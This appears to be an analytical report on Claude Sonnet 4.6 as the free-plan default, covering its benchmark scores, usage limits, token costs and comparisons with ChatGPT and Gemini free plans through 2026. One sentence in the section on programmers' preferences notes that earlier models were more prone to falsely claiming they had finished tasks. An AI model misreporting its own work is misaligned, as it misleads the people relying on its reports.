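Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives the model a score of 153 and ranks it fourth of the 160 models Epoch was tracking at its release. The page compares it with three other models, identified by developer and release date. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* confirms that the Anthropic model released on 5 February 2026, which scored 156, is Opus 4.6. The Google DeepMind model released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153, is Gemini 3 Pro.

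OpenAI released two models on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.2 and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives the ordinary version 155, so the one with 157 must be GPT-5.2 Pro.

On these figures the gap was four points, from 153 to 157. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153 on 18 November, 91 days before Sonnet 4.6 came out, so the lag was three months.

A dataset that Epoch AI took from the index on 1 September 2026 includes decimals, uncertainty ranges and one more strong rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on the same day as Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 has 152.2 points and GPT-5.3 Codex leads with 156.2, so the gap is again about four points. Gemini 3 Pro is again the first model to have reached Sonnet's score. Sonnet 4.6 ranks sixth instead of fourth, because five earlier models are ahead of it in this dataset.

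The same dataset can be used to follow the free plan's default model over time:

| Date in 2026 | Free default | Best public model | Gap | First model to reach the free default's score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Sonnet 4.5 (146.9), most likely | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | 9.3 points | o3, April 2025 | 306 days |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 (152.2) | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | 4.1 points | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 91 days |
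| 29 June | Sonnet 4.6 (152.2) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 10.3 points | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 223 days |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 (155.9) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 6.6 points | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 145 days |

The launch of Sonnet 4.6 more than halved the gap in a day. Its effect on the lag in months is less certain, because OpenAI's o3 leads Sonnet 4.5 by only about a tenth of a point. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* ranks Sonnet 4.5 second at its release, behind only GPT-5, from August 2025. By that ranking, the free plan was a little over six months behind on 16 February, rather than the ten months it would be if o3 were counted as ahead. Either way, free users moved several months closer to the frontier.

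Free-plan users of Haiku 4.5 gained more. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives the small model 143 points, ten fewer than Sonnet 4.6.

The lag of 91 days also has a wide margin of error. Epoch's 90% range for Sonnet 4.6 runs from 149.9 to 154.3. GPT-5 had reached Sonnet's score 194 days earlier if the true score was at the bottom of that range, and GPT-5.2 Pro had reached it 68 days earlier if it was at the top. Comparing Sonnet with Epoch's trend line for the best models, which rises by 14 points a year, gives a lag of about 140 days. This is longer than 91 days because Gemini 3 Pro was slightly below the line.

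The gap between free users and the best model soon widened again. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro increased it to 6.4 points on 5 March, and GPT-5.5 Pro increased it to 9.6 points on 23 April, nine weeks after Sonnet 4.6's launch. The gap was then slightly larger than on the day before the launch, although free users still had a better model than before.

### Where Sonnet matched its rivals and where it fell short

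Two models with the same overall score can be good at different things. Epoch's model pages include these results from individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71% | 75% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | – | 53% | 80% | – | 69% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 14% | 60% | 69% | 54% (Pro) | 31% |
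| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 82% | 87% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 78% | 86% | 94% | – | 91% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 31% | 36% | 47% | 37% | – |
| Chess puzzles | 10% | 23% | 21% | 48% | – |

Sonnet 4.6 was relatively strong at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair faults in existing programs, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and four percentage points lower than Opus 4.6. It did much worse on Terminal-Bench, where a model has to finish longer jobs by typing commands, and scored 27 points lower than Opus. That gap is so much larger than the one on SWE-bench that it may not be due only to the models. An agent's score also depends on the software that passes commands between the model and the computer, and two models' best results may come from different software.

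Sonnet 4.6 improved most over Sonnet 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. It scored 60%, about four times its predecessor's score and nearly twice Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini was ahead in science, mathematics and command-line work, which helps explain why the two had the same ECI score.

Sonnet 4.6 was weakest at recalling facts. It answered 36% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, against 47% for Opus 4.6. Google's next model, released two days after Sonnet, scored 74%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The free plan included web search, so this weakness mattered most when Claude answered from memory.

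Sonnet 4.6 did at least have more recent knowledge than Opus 4.6. Willison noted on launch day that Anthropic considered Sonnet's knowledge reliable up to August 2025, compared with May 2025 for Opus. A free user asking about events that summer might have got a better answer than a subscriber using Opus, if neither model searched the web.

Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the larger Opus 4.6 on office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks from a range of occupations. Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, but its lead over Opus 4.6 was within the margin of error, so the result is best read as a tie. GDPval-AA is also the benchmark closest to what free users could do with file creation.

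Sonnet 4.6 used 280 million tokens to complete the benchmark, compared with 160 million for Opus 4.6 and 58 million for Sonnet 4.5. Its price per token was 40% lower than that of Opus, but it used 75% more tokens, and Artificial Analysis found that the whole run cost slightly more with Sonnet. Sonnet matched Opus at this work when it could write at length, but the usage limit for free users discouraged long responses.

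Anthropic measured computer use with OSWorld, a benchmark of hundreds of tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Anthropic's chart shows Sonnet models improving steadily over sixteen months, but part of the rise could come from a change of test. Anthropic tested models before Sonnet 4.5 on the original benchmark, and Sonnet 4.5 and later models on a revised version with better tasks and grading.

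Anthropic wrote that early users saw "human-level capability" in tasks such as filling in a long web form, but acknowledged that the model was behind the most skilled people. Neither statement was very relevant to the free plan, which had no feature for operating a computer.

Anthropic also described Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation in which models compete to make the most profit. Sonnet 4.6 spent heavily on capacity for ten simulated months, then switched to making money near the end and finished well ahead. The result suggests that it could follow a plan over a long task, though free users would rarely see this in a chat because their usage is limited.

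Different models lead on other tests. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks. Within two days of Sonnet's launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the index with 57 points, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 53 and GPT-5.2 with 51. On the ECI, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 are level and GPT-5.2 Pro is ahead of both. Opus, the model Anthropic compared Sonnet with, was therefore very strong but not the strongest on every test.

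### What programmers preferred

Besides benchmark scores, Anthropic reported testers' preferences. Early testers in Claude Code preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 59% of the time.

A 59% preference is a modest lead, since the older Opus still won about four comparisons in ten. Its reliability depends on the number of comparisons, which Anthropic didn't give in the launch post. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be almost ten percentage points either way, just enough to include a tie. With 1,000, it would be three points, and Sonnet's lead would be clear. The 70% preference would be convincing even with only 100 comparisons.

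Anthropic also didn't say how it chose the testers or whether they knew which model they were using. People who know they are trying a new model may expect it to be better.

Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model 152 points on the index, one fewer than Sonnet 4.6 and four more than Sonnet 4.5. Testers' preferences follow the same order. They preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.5 by a narrow margin and to Sonnet 4.5 by a wider one. Anthropic's statement that programmers often preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.5, the best Claude model of November, is therefore believable. The statement did not cover Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave no preference figure for that comparison.

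Preferences also reflect habits that benchmarks can miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, led the Intelligence Index but ranked only seventh for coding on Arena, a site where users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The Claude Code testers said Sonnet 4.6 read existing code more carefully before changing it and was less likely to overcomplicate solutions. They also said it followed instructions better and was less likely to falsely claim that it had finished something.

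Free users did not have Claude Code, so the percentages don't apply directly to them, though some of the reasons behind them probably do. A model that follows instructions and reports its own failures honestly is just as useful to someone making a household budget, but more careful reading of a large body of code would make little difference to that person. Early customers also told Anthropic that the model's visual work had better layouts and needed fewer corrections, which would help with slides and documents. Those customers were businesses, and Anthropic selected their comments for its announcement.

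### From an API score to a free chat

Testers who use the API choose how much the model may reason, and they often choose a high setting because they usually want to find out how good it can be. Epoch's earlier snapshot lists Sonnet 4.5's score with "59k thinking", meaning the model could use up to 59,000 tokens to work on a problem. Using all of them would produce about 44,000 words of reasoning and cost almost 90 cents. The trade site Aigazine, a weaker source, reports that Epoch now takes each model's best result across all its settings, so the score of 153 probably reflects Sonnet 4.6's performance near its limit.

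Anthropic could hardly give every free message as much computing as Sonnet 4.6 uses at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Sonnet 4.6*, a later test, puts the cost at $2.49 per task, so eight tasks would cost about as much as a month of Claude Pro.

Models can score much lower when they reason less. In Epoch's September dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 158.7 points and GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick replies, has 143.6, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. These are separate models, so the comparison doesn't show how much Sonnet 4.6 lost when it answered quickly. Anthropic said Sonnet 4.6 performed well "even with extended thinking off", but gave no scores for that setting in the announcement.

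The free plan now included extended thinking, so its users were not limited to quick replies. They still had less control than developers, who can set the effort level and pay for as many attempts as they need.

Sonnet 4.6 can look up facts and do sums better in the app than benchmarks without tools indicate, because the app has web search and code execution.

The gap between API scores and free-plan results also depends on the request. Rewriting a polite letter to a landlord takes little reasoning, so a free user's result was probably close to the best the model could do. A difficult proof might need thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the API score could be well above what a quick free answer would achieve. The scores are more dependable evidence of the change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, because the free plan's restrictions applied to both models. However, Sonnet 4.6 tended to use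 more tokens, which could still have reduced its advantage in short chats.

### The free default in December 2026

Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.6 on the free plan with Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and then with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, as Willison (2026) reported that day in *Claude Sonnet 5.5*. Sonnet 5.5 was still the free model at the start of December. If free users had stayed on Sonnet 4.6, they would have been far behind by late 2026, when the best ECI score was 173, twenty points above Sonnet 4.6's.

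Version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, in use that September, puts all three Sonnets on the same scale. Sonnet 4.6 scored 30 at maximum effort. Sonnet 5.5 scored 56, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces the testers' announcement. That was 18 points more than Sonnet 5, which puts Sonnet 5 at 38, so most of the improvement over Sonnet 4.6 came with Sonnet 5.5.

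Sonnet 5.5 debuted in second place, two points behind Opus 5.5, which had 58. Before Opus 5.5, the best scores that Artificial Analysis had listed on version 4.3 were 53, for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 was the first model to reach 56, and Anthropic had released it on 22 September (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*), so the free plan reached that score six days after the frontier did.

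By 5 December the lag had grown to 74 days, still less than Sonnet 4.6's 91 days on its first day. The gap had also grown, because Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models since September, so it was at least two points in December. The two-point and four-point figures come from different indexes, so they don't show that the gap at launch had halved since February. The lags are a better comparison, though each still depends on the index used.

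Sonnet 5.5 came closer to the larger Opus 5.5 in some kinds of work than in others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) recommends Sonnet for well-defined everyday tasks and for documents, slides and spreadsheets, and Opus for complex work that needs careful judgment. Sonnet 5.5 scored two points below Opus on GDPval-AA. It scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder successor to the command-line test on which Sonnet 4.6 had done badly, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5.

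The question about free chats matters even more for this model. Sonnet 5.5 reached 56 points by using more output tokens per task than any model Artificial Analysis had tested before. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, with harder tests. Sonnet 5.5's score on this version varied by 29 points between the lowest and highest effort settings (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

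In the October results, Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points and the third-placed model had 55, so Sonnet 5.5 scored at most 55 at maximum effort and at most about 26 at low effort. Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model, scored 36 at maximum effort. Depending on the effort setting, the free plan's model could be a few points behind Opus 5.5 or more than thirty.

A lower effort setting is sometimes more useful than the highest one. Willison asked Sonnet 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At maximum effort, it used 128,000 tokens, which cost $1.28, and reached its token limit before producing a picture. One setting lower, it drew a good one for less than six cents.

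Willison also tried the free plan, which few testers do. He asked for a web page with a three-dimensional pelican on a bicycle, and the free version of Claude produced a working page that he called "a solid effort". This shows that a free user could get a fairly demanding piece of programming from one short request, though one test isn't enough to measure how much ability is lost between the API and the free plan.

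## Usage reports: how much a free user could do

Most press estimates from 2026 put Claude's free allowance at 15 to 40 short messages every five hours. Long documents and tools can use it up in fewer than ten messages, and one reviewer ran out within two. Anthropic doesn't publish a message count for the free plan, so the estimates are based on users' experience and a few hints in its help pages.

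### The five-hour session

A session starts with the user's first message, and the limit resets in full five hours later, according to Anthropic's help page on limits. Someone who starts at 9:00 has to wait until 14:00 whether they run out at 9:40 or 13:30. Journalists often call the session a "rolling" window, though under Anthropic's description the allowance doesn't return gradually as old messages expire.

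The free allowance varies with demand. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Does Claude have any message limits?* described a "session-based message limit" for free users. By November, Anthropic was calling it a "session-based usage limit". The newer wording is more accurate, because a message can range from a five-word question to a request to analyse a contract. Neither version gave a number, and in both Anthropic reserved the right to add other kinds of limit.

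Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* lists what affects the allowance, including message length, conversation length, attached files, tools, the choice of model and multi-step tasks such as creating files. Users can choose Haiku instead of Sonnet, and Engadget's *Claude AI* reported in June 2026 that the model menu also had effort settings from Low to Max. Higher effort uses up the allowance faster.

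### Where the estimates come from

In early March 2026, TechRadar's *5 things nobody tells you when you move from ChatGPT to Claude* gave the lowest press estimate, around 15 messages, or fewer when Anthropic's servers were busy. In June, Engadget gave 15 to 40 as a rule of thumb and warned that a few demanding prompts could reach the limit. SlashGear's *What Is The 5-Hour Limit On Claude's Free Plan* put the allowance at up to 40 short messages.

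Engadget and SlashGear don't explain how they arrived at their numbers. A personal blog post from July, *Claude AI Free Tier Limits 2026* (2026), partly explains its estimate of 15 to 40 messages. Its author used the free plan for a week and chose that range because the results roughly agreed with other people's estimates. In the tests, an afternoon of quick factual questions never reached the limit, while one analysis of a long document and three follow-up questions used up a whole session.

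That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since websites that estimate Claude's limits can copy from one another. A better test would be to send messages of a fixed length until reaching the limit, then repeat this at different times of day. The range is still plausible for short questions, but a user can't rely on it to predict their limit on a given afternoon.

Anthropic's own figures suggest a lower number. In September 2025, it told Pro subscribers to expect around 45 messages per session if their conversations were fairly short. Pro offered at least five times the free plan's usage at peak hours, which implies about nine messages for a free user.

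The figures of nine and 40 messages could both be right. Anthropic meant a "relatively short" conversation to be about 200 sentences of 15 to 20 words, or roughly 4,700 tokens. A user who asks one quick question in each new chat uses far less than that per message, and could send more than nine. Nine is probably a better guide than 40 for someone partway through a longer conversation at a busy time of day.

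The July blog post also estimates 30 to 100 messages a day. This assumes that a person uses two or three sessions, although a full day has room for almost five. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are flocking to Claude then realizing they can’t use it* reports that some users ran out after ten to fifteen substantial exchanges "on Opus on the free plan", but free users did not have Opus. The number must refer to a different model or a paid plan, so it is no use for estimating what the free plan allowed.

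### What a conversation costs in tokens

A long chat uses more of the allowance than the same number of separate questions because the model rereads the conversation before each answer. Suppose a user asks 20 questions of 200 tokens each, and Claude answers each one in 400 tokens. For the first answer, the model reads 200 tokens. For the second, it reads the first question, the first answer and the new question, which add up to 800 tokens. The amount it reads grows by 600 tokens each turn, to 11,600 for the twentieth answer.

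The model reads an average of 5,900 tokens per turn, or 118,000 over the whole chat, and writes 8,000 in total. At Sonnet 4.6's API prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the reading costs about 35 cents and the writing 12 cents, or about 47 cents altogether. The table compares this chat with some variations.

| Conversation | Tokens read | Tokens written | API price |
|---|---|---|---|
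| 20 turns in one chat | 118,000 | 8,000 | $0.47 |
| The same 20 questions in four chats of five turns | 28,000 | 8,000 | $0.20 |
| 40 turns in one chat | 476,000 | 16,000 | $1.67 |
| 20 turns, with a 40-page document attached at the start | 438,000 | 8,000 | $1.43 |
| 20 turns, with a 25,000-token connector result on turn 10 | 398,600 | 8,000 | $1.32 |
| 20 turns, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer | 118,000 | 48,000 | $1.07 |

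Doubling the length of the chat multiplies its usage by three and a half. Splitting the same questions among four chats cuts usage by more than half, which is why many guides advise starting a new chat for each topic.

The attached document has about 16,000 tokens, which the model processes again on every turn. Eight questions about it cost 49 cents, slightly more than the 20-turn chat without the document. This fits the July blog post's estimate that a 40-page PDF and a detailed summary can use up a free session in five to eight turns.

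A tool call adds to the total in two ways. The model processes the conversation again after the tool returns its result, and the result stays in the conversation for every later turn. In the table, one large result on turn 10 adds 84 cents. The secretary with the repair notes might need three results of that size, and each later correction to the spreadsheet would then cost more than 22 cents before Claude had written anything.

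Creating a file also takes a lot of writing, which costs five times as much per token as reading. A 3,000-token program to build a workbook is as long as seven or eight of the short answers in the example. If the program fails, Claude has to read the error and write a correction.

These sums are only a guide to the free plan, because Anthropic hasn't published a formula linking the allowance to API prices, and those prices are not what the computing costs the company. Caching stores text the model has already processed, which makes rereading it cheaper. With a 90% discount on reread text, for example, the 20-turn chat would cost about 17 cents. Anthropic also counts reused material in projects at a reduced rate toward its usage limits.

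Compaction helps in much longer conversations. Once a chat reaches 150,000 tokens, it costs 45 cents for the model to read it for each new question. Replacing the chat with a 5,000-token summary costs about 53 cents once and cuts the reading cost to 1.5 cents per question, so the total cost is lower by the second question.

At 600 tokens per turn, a chat would need 250 turns to reach that length, far more than any estimate for a free session. Free users are therefore more likely to need compaction when they work with large files or tool results. By then, Claude's rereading of the conversation has used much of their allowance, and Anthropic warns that conversations long enough to trigger compaction use more of the limit. SlashGear suggests compacting manually by asking Claude for a summary after about 20 messages and pasting it into a new chat.

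### What reviewers managed to finish

Journalists who tried the free plan mostly described single attempts, so their reports are better evidence of which tasks were possible than of how often those tasks succeeded. In early March, TechRadar's Graham Barlow used a free account to turn a screenshot of a table into a spreadsheet. Claude timed out twice with Sonnet 4.6. Barlow then switched to Haiku 4.5, which finished in about 30 seconds. He saved the result to Google Drive.

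Barlow's paid ChatGPT account had failed at a similar job. The free plan delivered a useful file, but not from the new default model. Barlow described the failures as time-outs, so the usage limit doesn't appear to have caused them.

According to a summary on daily.dev of *I almost ditched Claude over its brutal rate limits*, another reviewer reached the free plan's cap within two prompts and carried on by using Claude at quieter times. Claude then correctly calculated income in a tax spreadsheet after other AI tools had failed.

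*Claude Can Now Create PowerPoints and Spreadsheets*, a blog post by course seller Stephen Smith, describes a more complex file, a cash flow model with three scenarios. Smith reported that the Excel workbook Claude made needed only two label changes before it could go to a client. The post is evidence that Claude can create professional files, but not that a free user could make one in a single session.

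In February, Tom's Guide's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 is free to use right now* suggested tasks such as summarising a long report, writing a script to rename files and building a budget tracker in one sitting. It was less reliable on the plan's features, presenting the million-token context window and screen control as things free users could try. It also advised readers to start long sessions earlier in the day. This was poor advice for Americans by March, when Anthropic defined weekday peak hours as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time.

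Reports from paying subscribers give a sense of scale. Android Authority's *I made the move to Claude from ChatGPT, and I regret nothing* (2026) reported about 45 messages per session on Pro, usually enough for a project but easy to use up in rapid conversation. *Claude.AI Pro Plan quotas too small for deep research* (2026) describes another Pro subscriber who got at most one successful answer per session from the Research feature. Twice, even with Sonnet, a single question used up the session's quota before the answer was finished.

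Free users did not have Research, but they could ask Claude to combine web searches, connectors and file creation in one job. A job that uses a full Pro session would need at least five free sessions at peak hours. Even if the user could split it, the job would take most of a day and night.

### Outages and changes to the limits

Free users also lost time to faults. On 24 February, a week after the launch, Anthropic reported errors with Sonnet 4.6 that affected free and paid products for about an hour. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) records a fault on 16 March that lasted just over two and a half hours. The company first described it as a problem for free users and later confirmed that only they were still affected.

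Anthropic reported another fault the next day, lasting at least an hour and a half, and again said that it affected only free users. Both March faults fell within weekday peak hours. They suggest that Anthropic was having trouble serving the new default model to free users when demand was high, though the status reports don't give a cause.

Anthropic also changed its usage limits several times during the year. Free users were part of the changes in March but received none of the increases that followed:

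| Date in 2026 | Change | Free users included? |
|---|---|---|
| 13–28 March | Double five-hour usage outside weekday peak hours | Yes |
| 26 March | Five-hour allowance runs out faster at weekday peak hours | Yes |
| 6 May | Double five-hour limits for Claude Code; peak-hour reduction removed for Pro and Max | No |
| 13 May–19 August | Weekly limits for Claude Code raised by 50% | No |
| 14 September | Weekly limits for Claude Code permanently raised by 25% | No |

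Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* explains that the doubling on 13 March was automatic and did not count towards any weekly limit. Before the promotion ended, some users noticed their allowance running out unusually fast. *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, a personal record of the changes, dates the first complaints to around 23 March and describes usage meters jumping from 52% to 91% in minutes.

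TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* reported that Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed the tightening on X on 26 March. People on the Free, Pro and Max plans would use up their sessions faster between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Shihipar estimated that about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. PiunikaWeb (2026) added that Pro subscribers would notice the change most.

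The 7% figure includes only people who would newly reach a limit, not those who were already running out and would now do so sooner. Free users were more likely than subscribers to have been running out already, because they had the smallest allowance.

The increases in May followed a deal with SpaceX that gave Anthropic more computing capacity. Zenken's *Claude Usage Limits Explained* (2026) lists only paid plans among those that got the higher five-hour limits. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) explicitly excludes the free plan, and Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026) reports the same split between paid and free plans for September. Free users did not have Claude Code, but the end of the peak-hour reduction, which Anthropic announced only for Pro and Max, would have been useful to them.

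### The weekly limit

By 30 November 2026, the free plan also had a weekly limit. Anthropic's pricing page from that day describes free usage as limited "every 5 hours and every week" but doesn't give the size of either limit.

It is unclear when the weekly limit began. In June, SlashGear mentioned a weekly cap in the first paragraph of an article but wrote in the second that free users get up to 40 messages per session "with no weekly cap". In a March post, Shihipar told both free users and subscribers that their weekly limits had not changed. Free users may already have had a weekly limit by then, or Shihipar may have been thinking mainly of subscribers.

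Anthropic's help page on limits doesn't show when the free plan's weekly limit began either. In November 2025, Anthropic mentioned weekly limits there only for paid plans, and the wording was the same a year later. The pricing page is a better source for November 2026 because it lists the free plan's terms separately. The limit could be older than that page, though, because Anthropic had reserved the right to add one since at least July 2025.

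A weekly limit makes the daily estimates less useful, because a person who can send 100 messages on Monday may not be able to send 700 by Sunday. Spreading work across the day helps with the five-hour limit but doesn't increase the weekly allowance. Subscribers who run out can buy extra usage, while free users have to subscribe or wait for the reset, which could now be days away.

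## Published plan terms: Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini compared

In February 2026, free users who reached the limit on ChatGPT or Gemini could continue with a lighter model, while free Claude users had to wait. By December, OpenAI and Google had switched the main model on their free plans to a small one, and ChatGPT had dropped its limit on ordinary text messages. Anthropic still offered free users limited use of Sonnet, its middle model.

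### The plans in mid-February

The table shows the three free plans on 17 February, the day Sonnet 4.6 came out.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Gemini 3 Flash |
| After the limit | Wait for the reset | GPT-5 Instant Mini | Gemini 3 Flash in "Fast" mode |
| Message limit | Five-hour allowance, no published number | Reportedly ten GPT-5.2 messages every five hours | Daily limits on stronger modes, no published number |
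| Reasoning mode | Extended thinking, added at about this time | Thinking, from the tools menu | Thinking, plus some use of Gemini 3 Pro |
| File and app tools | File creation, connectors, skills | File uploads, apps, limited use of the coding tool Codex | File uploads, Deep Research, the Canvas editor |
| Memory | Not until 2 March | Yes | A "past chats" feature, possibly not on every plan |
| Advertising | None | Test in the United States | No sign of any |

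OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) support most of the ChatGPT column. GPT-5.2 Instant, a version for quick replies, had been the free default since 11 December 2025. That day, OpenAI also stopped switching free users to a reasoning model automatically, so they had to select Thinking themselves. An April entry lists GPT-5 Instant Mini as the fallback that OpenAI was then replacing. The terms of the February ad test refer to users' past chats and memories, which confirms that free accounts had memory.

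The five-hour window and the smaller fallback model are well supported, but the cap of ten messages, though plausible, is unconfirmed. The release notes give no number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June, describes a five-hour window for free users but adds that the limit can vary with the market, system conditions and individual use. It does give a limit of ten messages every five hours, but for subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, when they turn on Thinking.

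If the number is right, ChatGPT allowed fewer messages to its main model than most press estimates for Claude, which ranged from 15 to 40 short messages. After reaching that limit, ChatGPT users could continue with the smaller model.

9to5Google's *Gemini details AI Plus limits, rolls out NotebookLM integration on iOS*, from late January, and a help page that Google published in April both list the same terms for free Gemini users: "basic access" to the stronger modes and a context window of 32,000 tokens, or about 50 pages. These terms very likely applied in between, including in February.

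Gemini had three modes. Fast and Thinking used Gemini 3 Flash, the default since December according to Google's release notes, and Pro used the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Google warned that the free limits could change often. They were presumably lower than those of AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan, which allowed 30 Pro prompts and 90 Thinking prompts a day. Free users who reached the Pro or Thinking limit could continue the same chat with Fast.

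Google had already given free users a model this strong in November, when it opened Gemini 3 Pro to everyone. Gemini 3 Pro has the same score as Sonnet 4.6 on Epoch AI's index. Two days after the Sonnet launch, Google added the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to the Gemini app, with higher limits for subscribers. On Claude's free plan, however, Sonnet 4.6 was the default, so people got it without having to know about it or pick it.

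The free plans of ChatGPT and Gemini also included deep research, a type of tool that Anthropic kept for subscribers. Google's April page listed five Deep Research reports a month for free users, and in mid-February OpenAI was extending an improved version of its deep research tool to free accounts. OpenAI had also opened its app directory, the counterpart of Claude's connectors, to all logged-in users in December, though some functions depended on the plan.

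Claude had a clearer lead over Gemini in making files. Android Sage's *Gemini April 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Gemini began making downloadable files for free and paid users that April. The formats included Word, Excel, PDF and Google Slides, but the site doesn't list PowerPoint. The size of Claude's lead over ChatGPT is harder to judge. In December OpenAI had promoted GPT-5.2 Thinking for better spreadsheets and slideshows, and free users could select Thinking. However, the release notes don't show that free accounts could download finished files in February.

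### ChatGPT moves to Luna

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's free default four times in eight months. GPT-5.3 Instant arrived on 3 March and GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May, both with a limit and a smaller fallback model. GPT-5.6 Luna followed in August and GPT-6 Luna in October.

ChatGPT first moved free users to a smaller model for reasoning. From 18 March, free users who selected Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini. Subscribers had the full GPT-5.4 Thinking and got the mini version only after reaching their limit.

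On 6 August OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default model for Free and Go users that week, and that their text chats would be unlimited from the following week. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes Luna as the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models. Free users also got a Think button for harder questions, but not the slider that let subscribers choose how long the model reasoned.

In OpenAI's own tests, Luna was more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, despite its size. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* reports results for questions about finance, medicine and law. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol, the subscribers' model. The test covered only three subjects and measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how Luna compared on long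 or difficult tasks.

"Unlimited" applies to everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits for file and image uploads, data analysis and image creation. Engadget also lists limits for deep research, voice, Codex and Work. Work is an agent for longer tasks, and free users could reach it only through the desktop app. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of most of these limits. According to Engadget, OpenAI had replaced a five-hour window with a single weekly limit by August.

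A chat can also fill up. In June the free context window for GPT-5.5 Instant was 16,000 tokens, half the size of Gemini's in April and less than a tenth of the 200,000 that Tom's Guide gave for Claude. It held about 25 pages if Gemini's held about 50. OpenAI may have enlarged the window for Luna, but its FAQ still says that users can start a new chat when one is full, sometimes with a summary of the old one. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction. Compaction in Claude carries the same risk, but the user can stay in the same chat.

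GPT-6 Luna started reaching free users on 8 October, a day after subscribers began to get GPT-6 Sol. With the new models, ChatGPT could include interactive elements in an answer, such as a calculator or a bill splitter, and start answering while it was still thinking or using tools.

OpenAI's FAQ still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model in early December, although OpenAI had edited the page within the previous day. The release notes are better evidence because they give the date of the change and the model each plan got. No entry through the end of October reverses the change, so that line in the FAQ is probably out of date.

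Free ChatGPT users gained tools over the same months. ChatGPT became available inside Excel and Google Sheets in May, PowerPoint in July and Word in September, with limited use on the free plan. From August, free users could have up to three scheduled tasks, each running no more than once a day. In October, free users in the United States could connect their bank accounts and ask about their spending. Anthropic launched a similar feature in November for subscribers only.

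OpenAI also began extending ads to Free and Go users in Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April and to those in Britain in June.

### Gemini gives free users more models, then fewer

On 17 May Google introduced an allowance based on how much computing a user's requests need. Complex prompts, long chats and demanding features use it up faster. It refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit, so it works much like Claude's. AI Plus subscribers got twice the free allowance, and AI Pro subscribers got four times the free allowance.

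Many Gemini users ran out of their allowance sooner than they expected. Thurrott's *Google Tweaks Gemini's New Usage Limits After Listening to Feedback* (2026) reports that Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, announced several fixes on 29 May. Prompts to Flash-Lite, the lightest model, would no longer count towards the allowance. 9to5Google reported that users who reached a cap could move automatically to a lighter model.

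For the next four months, free Gemini users had a small model that didn't use up their allowance and limited access to stronger models. Google also kept improving the stronger models, releasing Gemini 3.5 Flash to everyone in May and 3.6 Flash in July.

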